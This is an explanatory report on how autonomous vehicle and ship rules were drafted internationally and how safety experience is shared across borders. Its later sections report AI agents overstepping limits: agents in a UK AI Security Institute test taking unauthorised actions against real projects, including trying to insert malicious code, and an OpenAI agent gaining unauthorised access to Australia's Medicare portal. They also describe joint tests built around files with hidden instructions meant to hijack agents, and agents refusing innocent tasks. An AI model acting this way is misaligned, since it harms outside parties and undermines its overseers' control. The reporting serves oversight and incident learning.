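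The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling hazards from development until long after the vehicles are on the road. Regular audits by people inside and outside the company provide evidence that it does. Auditors examine the organisation more than the vehicle. They might check, for instance, whether a fault that a test driver reports reaches the engineers who can fix it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objects that regulating a company's procedures does not guarantee any minimum level of safety on the road. Any process standard has this weakness.

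Testing must combine simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run thousands of scenarios in which a child runs out from behind a parked van, which would be too dangerous to try on a real street. But the results are unreliable if the simulated sensors detect more than the real ones would. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulations are credible and explain their limitations. Authorities check whether the chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and they can ask for more tests. The Alliance complains that the draft covers details as small as the qualifications of individual staff but never states how much testing is enough.

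The manufacturer combines this material in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. Suppose a company wants to rule out a repeat of the accident in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. It might claim that its taxi will not make a collision worse, argue that this is because the taxi stays still after any impact, and offer simulated impacts and track tests with dummies as evidence. An assessor would then look for gaps, such as an impact too slight for the sensors to detect.

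The rules do not leave this choice entirely to the manufacturer. The draft required a vehicle to stay where it stopped after a collision until a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance replied that in many parts of the United States such an agent may not arrive quickly. A stationary car on a dark motorway is also a hazard, so the requirement needs some qualification.

Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and revise its hazard analysis accordingly. Deciding which events to report is the hard part. The draft listed injuries that need medical attention, which the Alliance says could cover someone who seeks a bandage at a pharmacy. It also listed damage that requires a tow, although a minor knock to a sensor can immobilise a driverless car.

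Waiting for crashes would make monitoring slow, so the European Commission has looked for earlier warning signs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 it presented tests of such signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. These results are useful, but driverless cars may crash in ways that human drivers do not.

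Last, the manufacturer must fit a data storage system that records safety-related information about the automated driving. It must protect the data against tampering and make them available in standard formats through an electronic interface. Investigators in different countries can then read the same kind of record, which would also help countries pool driving data. CLEPA warns that storing more data than necessary would complicate vehicles and raise costs. Both concerns are reasonable, and the right amount of data depends on which accidents investigators will need to reconstruct.

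### Whether the rules came first

Guichard recalled in 2024 that rules for electric cars were ready before the cars were, and said that rules for hydrogen vehicles were also in place in case manufacturers began mass-producing them. He also said that no mass-produced Level 4 car was for sale.

That was a fair description of the cars people could buy, but robotaxi companies run their cars as fleets instead of selling them. The Cruise accident had happened eight months before he spoke. In 2025 the robotaxi fleets of China and the United States more than doubled to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen large cities, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by The Straits Times. National and local authorities had let all of them onto the road without a common international rule.

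However, the same agency expects between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035. The 2025 fleet is only about 1 per cent of the lower figure. The UN rules came too late to govern the first services but probably early enough to shape most of the vehicles that people will ride in. In Collingridge's terms, the regulators had some experience of what goes wrong and could still act on it.

### Whether they prevented divergence

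In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), Guichard says the regulation's greatest achievement is replacing fragmented national approaches. Some fragmentation had already happened, since many US states had their own rules and the EU had regulated fully automated vehicles in 2022. The EU text on EUR-Lex already required a safety management system, criteria for judging simulations, and data from vehicles in use.

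The UN text therefore partly codified existing practice. WP.29's groups may also have influenced that practice, because they had been working on these ideas since at least 2019. Many delegates were familiar with the duties by the time they voted, which must have made agreement easier.

China provides the best evidence that the talks prevented some divergence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's delegate told GRVA in January 2026 that its regulation was based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. China published its mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and will apply it to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Without the UN draft, China would probably have written a less compatible standard, though nobody can know how much less. The additional provisions may still mean more work for foreign manufacturers.

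The United States has moved less toward adopting the UN text. The law firm Sidley thinks it "almost certainly" will not write the text into federal regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. It is considering several chapters, including ones on safety management systems, safety cases and data reporting, so American firms may prepare similar evidence without being legally required to.

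The two countries with the large robotaxi fleets therefore remain outside mutual recognition for these vehicles. A company that satisfies regulators in Shenzhen or Phoenix still needs an approval under the 1958 agreement before it can sell the same vehicle in Europe. The Alliance would like some reciprocity between the two treaty groups eventually. For now, the common text makes it easier to reuse evidence but does not remove the need for a second approval.

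Even so, this is better than what happened with ordinary car parts. In 2019 Axios reported that regulators still could not agree on common standards for headlamps and side mirrors. An engineer at the standards body SAE International blamed rules from before the industry became global. The parts themselves were well understood, but countries' existing rules prevented agreement. The comparison supports starting talks early, even when the final text has to wait.

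### Why so many countries could agree

Countries were able to agree partly because the rules specify duties and evidence and leave the technique open. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the text relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer can meet such requirements with cameras alone or with cameras and lasers, and a government can check compliance before or after sale. The international carmakers' association credited the text with bridging the two treaties and their different certification systems.

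But WP.29 had adopted Regulation 157 six years earlier, and it was specific enough to include a speed limit. The regulation covered one function on one kind of road, under a treaty that lets countries opt out of rules they object to. Countries can apparently agree on details too, if the subject is narrow enough.

The weakness of the 1998 agreement also made the second vote easier, because American officials could support the text in Geneva without committing to apply it at home. The Alliance backed the vote too, but listed serious objections to any use of the text in US law, which requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable. The lack of numbers in the text helped the delegates agree, but it is also one of the main obstacles to making the rules binding in the United States.

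GRVA's chair, Richard Damm, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". Whether he is right will depend mostly on the people who judge the safety cases. Two competent assessors could read the same case and reach different conclusions, since nobody has defined how well a careful human drives. Under the 1958 agreement, the other countries accept the first authority's judgement, so a manufacturer could take its vehicle to the least demanding authority and sell it across the whole group. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for competent staff applied to authorities that only receive approvals. Britain's delegate answered that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals.

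WP.29's working parties have begun trying to get authorities to apply the rules in the same way. GRVA submitted a guidance and interpretation document for this purpose to WP.29's November 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, GRVA also opened a regular workshop where authorities can compare how they apply the rules in practice. Both measures will help only if authorities discuss difficult cases candidly, including approvals they later regretted.

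### What the negotiators left for later

Adopting the rules did not show that any particular vehicle is safe. Under the mandate for the next phase, negotiators expect at least two rounds of amendments, with interim drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments will change rules that are by then binding in many countries, whereas the IMO plans to keep its code for ships voluntary while experience accumulates.

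The regulation has some basic gaps. In October 2026 British officials listed requirements that it gives no specific method for assessing. They also proposed considering rules for what a vehicle should do when expected help from a remote operator does not come. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with a European road safety group, want the vehicle to keep safe control throughout a handover to its user, and to move to a safer state if the user is not ready in time.

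Japan raised a more fundamental problem at the same session. Some companies now use end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Such systems can respond more flexibly and work with less detailed maps. But investigators may struggle to reproduce a mistake or trace its cause, because the system has no separate components to examine. The rules permit this design because they do not prescribe a technique, but the safety case then lacks much of the evidence that engineers would normally include.

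Japan suggests identifying the problems first, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own, and only then amending the text. The Netherlands has proposed a separate management system for AI that would regulate how companies collect data, train models and control changes, without requiring a new approval for every model update. This would let the rules keep pace with the software, but would rely even more on auditors to notice when an update has made a vehicle less safe.

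## How autonomous ships got a provisional code first

IMO's code for autonomous ships is still voluntary, and IMO members plan to revise it before making it binding. Japan and Russia explained this order in a joint paper to IMO (2022). They accepted that a binding code was essential but expected autonomous ships to start operating before it was finished. They therefore asked for early voluntary guidelines on risk assessment, operating conditions, training and certification, all of which the code now covers.

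The code still took a long time. Three IMO committees began reviewing the existing rules in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Those rules were written for ships with at least a minimum crew on board.

### The timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the main dates after that:

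| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary code takes effect for cargo ships |
| December 2026 | The committee takes up the framework for an experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work on the binding code begins |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the binding code |
| 1 January 2032 | The binding code enters into force |

During the experience-building phase, governments and companies report how the code works in practice. The committee had hoped to draft a framework for this phase in May, but the working group ran out of time, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. The next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so the code will have been in use for more than five months before governments can agree on what to report. At that session, a working group is to design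 a reporting template, specify a data repository and decide what to ask of IMO's technical sub-committees.

IMO's revised road map, annexed to the May report, divides the phase into collecting data, analysing them and drafting the binding code. It provides for four interim summaries and one comprehensive report. It also includes an assessment of whether the binding code is mature enough, after which IMO may change the date of entry into force. Because this assessment is part of the plan, governments can more easily postpone a weak text without appearing to abandon the project.

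*Towards MASS social implementation* (2023), by ClassNK, a Japanese society that inspects and certifies ships, gives the earlier schedule, with a voluntary code in 2024 and a binding one in force in 2028. The voluntary code is two years late, and the binding one is now planned for 2032.

### Handing over control of a ship

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* uses goal-based rules in its chapters on navigation, remote operation, fire safety and other technical subjects. A prescriptive rule would name the equipment or procedure, but each of these chapters starts with a goal and breaks it down into functional requirements. Many of the requirements also have expected performances, which describe what a ship must be able to do to meet them.

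For example, when one control centre on shore hands a ship to another, the goal is safe and secure remote operation, and the functional requirement is that the transfer should be safe and secure. The expected performances are more useful to an inspector, who would have very little to check with only the goal and the requirement. Two places can never control the ship at the same time, both the ship and the centre must show clearly who has control, and the ship can never be without control during the transfer. The transfer also has to work while a centre is failing.

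A hypothetical prescriptive rule might instead require an officer on the bridge to turn a key to "remote" and confirm the transfer by radio within 60 seconds. This would work well on a ship with a bridge and an officer, but a ship with neither could not sail legally until IMO amended the rule. The goal-based wording applies equally to a key, an exchange of encrypted messages or some later method, because the inspector still has to find out whether two people could steer at once. But testing software for that fault takes more skill and time than checking a key.

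The code gives designers less freedom than the word "goal" suggests. To satisfy a functional requirement, a ship must meet all the expected performances attached to it, except where its design already complies with applicable IMO rules. Even an entirely new approach must meet them. The authority can, however, waive whole chapters that do not fit the way the ship will operate.

### The master stays human

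The first two parts of the code are prescriptive and contain the rules on the master, the person in command of a ship. Every autonomous ship must have a human master with the means to intervene. The master may work on shore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible for the ship at a time.

These rules can also stay in place when the technology changes. They specify who is responsible but not which screens or controls that person uses, so a company can replace the whole control room and still comply. IMO would have to amend the code to let software act as master, and it probably wants that decision to require a new agreement.

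Friedman (2026), working from an advanced draft, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that a function that needs human oversight is hardly autonomous as the code defines the term. The adopted definition weakens this objection somewhat because it covers equipment that determines its actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". For example, a navigation system can steer by itself all night while a person remains able to overrule it.

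Her practical concern is harder to answer. Under the adopted code, the responsible crew or remote operators should be able and prepared to take over at all times, without risk to the task. That is demanding for someone who has watched a screen for six hours, and more so for someone watching several ships. The code allows one centre to run several ships but does not say how many a single operator may supervise, though experience could eventually support a number. The decision is left to the authorities that approve the staffing, who may need to review an approval when a centre takes on a second ship.

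### A provisional specification for cars

ISO used a similar sequence for cars. ISO 26262 deals with electronics that malfunction, but a driver-assistance system can also cause an accident when every part works as designed. A camera may miss a pedestrian against a low sun, or an emergency braking system may mistake an overhead metal sign for an obstacle. In 2019 ISO published ISO/PAS 21448 to deal with such hazards. Engineers call this field the safety of the intended functionality.

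ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) with the support of a simple majority of the committee members who vote, whereas a full standard needs broader approval. A PAS lasts for three years, and the committee may extend it once for up to three more. ISO must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

The 2019 text sorted driving scenarios by whether they were known and whether they were hazardous. Engineers were to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and use analysis, simulation and driving to search for unknown ones. Companies could begin this work without a theory of how neural networks interpret sensor data.

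ISO published the full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022, and the main change was its wider scope. The earlier specification was intended mainly for emergency systems and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, where a person is still driving, and it warned that higher levels might need additional measures. The standard covers Levels 1 to 5, including cars that need no driver. A separate clause covers what companies should do once vehicles are in operation, when they may discover hazardous scenarios that their tests missed.

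The vocabulary also became more precise. The standard distinguishes poor specification, where engineers specified the wrong behaviour, from poor performance, where the system cannot do what they specified. It also replaced "triggering event" with "triggering condition", which better describes something that persists, such as a low sun that lasts all afternoon. The basic method remained, so companies that had adopted the 2019 text could keep much of their work.

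It is hard to tell how many of these changes came from companies' experience with the specification. ISO had already anticipated its use at higher levels in the 2019 text, so it was partly completing work it had planned. The example shows that a provisional text can be useful and then be replaced by a fuller one within about three years, but it is weaker evidence that ISO learned systematically from the text's users.

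IMO's code has no comparable expiry date. If governments never agree on a binding version, the voluntary one can simply stay in place.

### Too few ships to count accidents

IMO's plan depends on having experience to learn from. In May, Japan told the committee about the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project, which ran trials with four vessels and two control centres.

Such a fleet cannot show that autonomous ships are as safe as crewed ones. Even if 20 ships each sailed for five years (100 ship-years) without a serious accident, by the usual statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about three serious accidents per 100 ship-years. If governments agree on a template in December 2026 and start drafting the binding code in 2028, they will have between one and two years of reports by then, not five.

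The code partly makes up for this by covering individual functions, not just crewless ships. A cargo ship with a full crew can fall under it if, for example, software handles collision avoidance and the authority finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for that function. IMO also invites governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to ships below 500 gross tonnage, which it doesn't formally cover. Both provisions could add ships to the sample, although a system that performs well with officers on the bridge may do worse without them.

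The phase can also succeed without measuring accident rates, because its purpose, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, is to find where the evidence calls for amending or adding to the code. A few ships are enough to show that operators can't take over in the time allowed, or that two requirements conflict. In May one delegation said there was too little experience to decide whether a shore centre could count as an extension of the ship's bridge under watchkeeping rules. The adopted code lets each authority decide, which may at least produce different cases to compare.

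### Reporting is voluntary too

The code requires systems to record enough data to reconstruct the ship's operations, including decisions made by software. Companies must keep the data for at least 30 days and give them to the ship's authority or to accident investigators on request. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026) traces the logging provisions to a drafting group that wanted to support early operations and accident investigation.

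Under those provisions, nothing is sent to IMO. They work well enough after a collision, when investigators are certain to ask for the record, but people outside the company may not know about a near miss, and the company may delete the record after a month. The companies and governments that volunteer information are also likely to be those that want the technology to succeed. Russia, for instance, has reported on the autonomous ships that sail under its flag.

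Several members have proposed remedies. Japan wants a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback. South Korea wants the phase to have three stages, modelled on the one IMO ran for its ballast water convention. The association One Sea asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. According to IMO's report, some delegations wanted to avoid making the phase too burdensome, and others pointed out that developing countries have few specialists to spare.

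A form makes reports comparable but does not require anyone to fill it in. National authorities could require near-miss reports themselves, because the code lets them attach operating conditions when they approve a ship. A handful of countries with most of the trials could collect much of the evidence this way without waiting for the rest of IMO's members.

### When inspectors read the words differently

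The code requires that the crew or remote operators have "ample time" and "sufficient information" before they take control. One authority might accept 30 seconds and another might insist on ten minutes, and both could defend their reading. The code also leaves several matters, such as a ship's minimum staffing, "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the authority of the country where the ship is registered.

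The drafters removed some of the ambiguity before the code was adopted. *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), from the classification societies' association IACS, traces terms to their source documents and argues for leaving out the ambiguous ones. In IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS then checked the draft for gaps and unclear wording. For instance, they proposed deleting a passage on navigation records because the general rule on data logging already covered it. The adopted navigation chapter does not contain the passage.

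IMO is also working on the phrase about the authority's satisfaction, which appears in many of its rules. InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments* (2026) lists a drafting group on guidelines for such provisions. The guidelines could narrow the differences, but only comparing actual handovers would show an inspector how many seconds are ample.

Authorities can check one another to some extent. A ship's certificate lapses when the ship moves to another country's register, and the new authority must be fully satisfied before it issues its own, so an owner can't get an easy approval in one country and transfer it to a stricter one, as a carmaker may be able to do under the binding vehicle rules. The owner can still keep the ship on the lenient register and sail it elsewhere, but the approval loses much of its commercial value if ports refuse the ship. IMO's resolution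 urges governments to facilitate these ships' operation only if they are satisfied that the ships comply, and at least one state reserved the right to regulate their entry into its waters.

### Five and a half years before the code binds

From July 2026 to January 2032, no ship will have to follow the code under international law, but autonomous ships must still comply with the treaty on the safety of life at sea and the international rules for preventing collisions. An owner who wants to sail without a crew needs the authority's agreement wherever those older rules depend on having people on board. The code gives the authority a method for deciding whether to agree, and the danger is that an authority might grant exemptions without using it.

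Most of the delay comes from collecting experience and drafting, for which the plan allows four years. The formal procedure between adoption and entry into force takes another 18 months. Amendments to the safety treaty generally become binding unless enough governments object. Other amendments that the committee adopted in May 2026 will take effect in January 2028 unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object by July 2027. Shortening the formal procedure would save IMO little time, but the earlier stage could easily take longer than planned. In January 2026, for example, IMO extended a separate experience-building phase on underwater noise, according to its *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 12)* (2026).

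Practitioners disagree about whether the schedule is slow. gCaptain, a shipping news site, calls it compressed for an industry where regulations usually take decades to change. Several delegations told the committee that 2032 appeared unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that the date was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and accepted that it might have to reconsider. Others warned against putting the 2030 date ahead of the quality of the rules.

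The drafters wrote the code so that it could later become mandatory, and a country can make compliance a condition of registration for its own ships without waiting for either date. That would produce experience with the text that IMO intends to revise, although the country's shipowners might have to change their ships again for the binding version.

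## How practitioners' experience crosses borders

In its experience-building phase, the IMO assumes that an incident on one country's ship can change what engineers do in another country. That takes several steps, and people can lose part of the lesson at each one.

### One report from event to standard

Suppose the software in a driverless shuttle in Osaka classifies a man carrying a mattress across the road as furniture left at the kerb. The shuttle brakes late and comes within half a metre of him. He jumps back and nobody is hurt.

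The man has walked away, and software that failed to recognise a person cannot flag its own mistake. The company will find the event only if an engineer searches the logs for signs of trouble, such as sudden braking, before the company deletes them.

The engineer then writes a record, and whatever she leaves out is probably lost permanently. In its first reports to the US road safety regulator about its San Francisco accident, Cruise left out that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a short standard record for incidents involving AI agents. It would cover the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence, how people detected and contained the incident, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions under which work resumed. Investigators would also separate what they observed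 from what they think the agent intended. That separation is sensible because an agent's fluent account of its own conduct is much weaker evidence than a log of the tools it used.

Before an incident record leaves the company, someone removes details that identify the firm and the people involved. If they delete the street and the time of day, an analyst can no longer work out that one of those people had a low sun behind him. This conflict between protecting identities and explaining the incident is sharper for AI agents. MeriTalk reported that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, said investigators need the prompts, outputs and tool records, but that these may contain sensitive information.

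On its own, the incident in the Osaka report looks like a freak event. An analyst who also has reports from Oslo, about a woman carrying a canoe, and Phoenix, about a builder behind a sheet of plywood, can see a general weakness in recognising people whose outlines are partly hidden. Nobody will see that weakness if the reports sit in separate national databases, each in a different language.

A warning then has to reach engineers who can act on it, and one as vague as "Beware of unusual pedestrians" would be of little use to them. With AI agents, a detailed warning can also help attackers, so Eurasia Review suggests confidential technical reports for regulators and affected operators, and public summaries for everyone else.

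Last, a standards committee may add people carrying large objects to the scenarios that manufacturers must test. This can take years. The committee may also reduce the lesson to a single test with a mattress, which a manufacturer could pass without fixing the general weakness.

A British case went through the early steps fairly quickly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review reports that in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people, including one attempt to insert malicious code into public software. The software's maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute published the episode on 4 August and by 1 October had described the stronger isolation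 and monitoring it had added. Other testers could copy those measures without waiting for a standard, though US agencies published voluntary guidance on such events later in October.

### What pooling does to the numbers

Countries can share counts of serious events as well as practitioners' accounts of them. If serious events happen independently at a constant rate of r per million km, the chance of seeing none in n million km is e^(−rn). At the usual 95 per cent level, the highest rate compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. The estimate for 20 autonomous ships in the previous section used the same rule.

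A country whose driverless vehicles have covered 2 million km without a serious event can claim only that the rate of such events is below 1.5 per million km. Ten such countries together have 20 million km and can claim a rate below 0.15 per million km.

Pooling reports also makes each country more likely to learn of a rare failure. If the true rate is 0.1 failures per million km, a country with 2 million km has only an 18 per cent chance of recording one. The ten countries together have an 86 per cent chance. If they do not share reports, most of them will not know that the failure exists.

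The ten imaginary countries' pooled 20 million km would be too little to show that driverless cars have a lower death rate than the US average. That would take about 440 million km without a death, or 22 times as far. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) quotes an earlier estimate that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough. Waymo has since driven about 16 times the pooled distance, so pooling helps most for countries with small fleets and for systems that nobody operates in large numbers, such as autonomous ships.

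All of this holds only if the systems, conditions and definitions are comparable. Suppose nine of the countries run their vehicles on dry motorways, where serious events practically never happen, and the tenth runs them in snowy cities, where the true rate is 1 per million km. There is a 14 per cent chance that the tenth country sees no event in its 2 million km. The pooled data would then give an upper limit of 0.15 per million km, which is nearly seven times too low for the snowy cities. The tenth country's own data would give an upper limit of 1.5, which is less precise but correct.

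Countries have to exchange the distances driven as well as the events, broken down by type of road, weather and software version, so that regulators can combine data from similar conditions. But each division leaves less data in each group, which weakens the conclusions regulators can draw. This is another reason to share accounts of individual failures, since a clear description of a case like the man with the mattress is useful whatever the distance driven.

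### Pilots and an agency that cannot punish them

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The US aviation regulator responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many pilots did not trust the regulator, because it could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to receive the reports instead. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so NASA's analysts can telephone the reporter to fill in gaps. They then return the strip, and NASA no longer knows who sent the report. The analysts warn the regulator and others about urgent hazards and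 put the anonymous text into a public database.

Reporting an event can also spare a pilot a penalty. If the regulator later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will generally waive the penalty as long as the pilot reported the event within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and no crime or accident was involved. The regulator can still investigate and record the violation.

The best evidence that the design works is that people use it. NASA has received roughly two million reports, and Britain set up a similar programme in 1982, after which other countries did the same. Showing that the reports prevented accidents is much harder. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Voluntary reports also can't be used to calculate accident rates, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

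Part of this design does not transfer to autonomous systems. A pilot knows what happened in the cockpit and has a personal reason to report it. When a driverless car makes an error, the main record is often a data file that belongs to the company. Protecting individuals still helps an engineer who finds something alarming in the file, but the company decides whether anyone outside sees it.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

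The nuclear industry had to get organisations to share information, but sharing a warning did not always lead to a timely fix. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania found that lowering the control rods in a reactor of the Chernobyl type could briefly raise its power instead of reducing it. The designers informed other plants and promised changes, but they had not corrected the rods by April 1986, when the same effect contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

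Three years after the Chernobyl accident, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members are companies, not governments. They send WANO reports of events at their plants, and its staff analyse these and issue recommendations on the important ones. Teams of engineers from other plants also visit each member for several weeks and check, among other things, whether it has acted on the recommendations. The findings are confidential, so the host has less reason to hide problems.

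WANO's own indicators show that unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble in a plant, fell by more than half between 1990 and the mid-2000s. National regulators and better equipment must account for some of that decline. Fukushima Daiichi is a serious counterexample. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment, and the French operator then strengthened its defences. Fukushima Daiichi's owner, also a WANO member, still left the plant's emergency power exposed to flooding, and the 2011 tsunami knocked it out. WANO then increased its visits from every six years to every four.

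Nuclear operators have an unusually strong motive to help one another, since an accident at one plant can close plants elsewhere, and most operators do not compete for the same customers. Robotaxi companies do compete, although the Cruise accident did the whole industry some harm. The peer visit is probably WANO's most useful idea for autonomous systems, because it does not rely on a company to recognise and report its own weaknesses.

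### A golf cart studied in Britain and Japan

Researchers on driverless vehicles have tried a smaller exchange, in a project called TIGARS. Its members came from the safety consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, in Britain, and from two universities and the company Witz in Japan. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, helped to fund the project.

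The team tested a self-driving golf cart that used cameras, a laser scanner and a neural network trained to recognise common objects. They ran some tests entirely in simulation. In others, the real cart ran on rollers in a laboratory while they placed printed panels of cars and people in front of it.

The network often classified the panel with a picture of a car as a bed, perhaps because of the white space around the picture. It mistook another piece of laboratory equipment for a fridge. After a braking instruction, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely, so one false alarm could halt it. The laser scanner, part of the safety monitor meant to cover the cameras' blind spot, sometimes missed an obstacle there.

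None of these three problems appeared in the simulation. The simulator could process only about 57 seconds of data in a minute, and its timing varied from run to run. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that engineers who change the software and repeat a test therefore cannot assume that the change caused any difference in the result.

This was one golf cart at an early stage of development, and the bed reflects the printed panel as much as the network. But the team published its failures in enough detail for engineers in a third country to avoid them, which companies seldom do. The finding about simulation also supports the later UN requirement that manufacturers show their simulations are credible, though there is no sign that the negotiators took the requirement from TIGARS. York used the wider programme to produce free guidance on safety cases for machine learning and has continued the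 work in its Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

### Testing the same agents in nine languages

Governments have arranged a larger exchange on AI agents through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024, which links national bodies that test advanced models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and agreed on a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

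The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led the first pilot test in November 2024, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). A second exercise followed in February 2025. The third was the first to test agents, and the network published its results in Vancouver on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise.

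*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of testing, and Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other AI models and people who knew the language then judged every run.

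The better agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the other about 23 per cent. These rates are low partly because the test also counted an agent as failing if it refused an innocent task or could not operate the tools. About 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate covering such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret.

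Native speakers found problems that the scores alone would not have shown. One agent scored better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian institute, which studied the Farsi results, found that the agent was often just less able to use its tools in Farsi, so it left harmful tasks unfinished. The institute expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A country that tested only in English could not have discovered this.

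The AI judges disagreed with the human judges on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. An institute that relies on an AI judge to save money should therefore check a sample by hand.

The UK institute led the second strand, on cybersecurity. A keyword search suggested that faults in the test computers had affected 13 per cent of one agent's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways, but their scores may understate their abilities. The participants recommend checking the records of each run before trusting the totals.

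The exercise was too small to rank agents or languages, since each agent attempted the fraud and leakage tasks only once per language. It was meant to improve the method, and there is some evidence that it did. After annotators in the previous round complained, the organisers kept the AI judges' verdicts off the sheets where people recorded their own. They also used two AI judges instead of one. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later exercise that follows up on the innocent tasks in which agents had mishandled private data.

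The network passes on testing methods fairly well, but it gives companies nowhere to report an incident, as one of its members found out in 2026.

### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

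| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the access |
| 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI had a record; Australia had no notice |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had the notice; the Prime Minister's office did not |

OpenAI found its agent's access to the Medicare web portal in a review of billions of past agent runs. It began the review after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 10 September it e-mailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had tested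 agents with eight other members of the network, was among the bodies that heard only after nine days.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. But OpenAI had a record of the weakness for at least 29 days before it told the people who could fix it, and others could have found it in that time. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if his figure fits only the worst cases, attackers had a long time to exploit this weakness.

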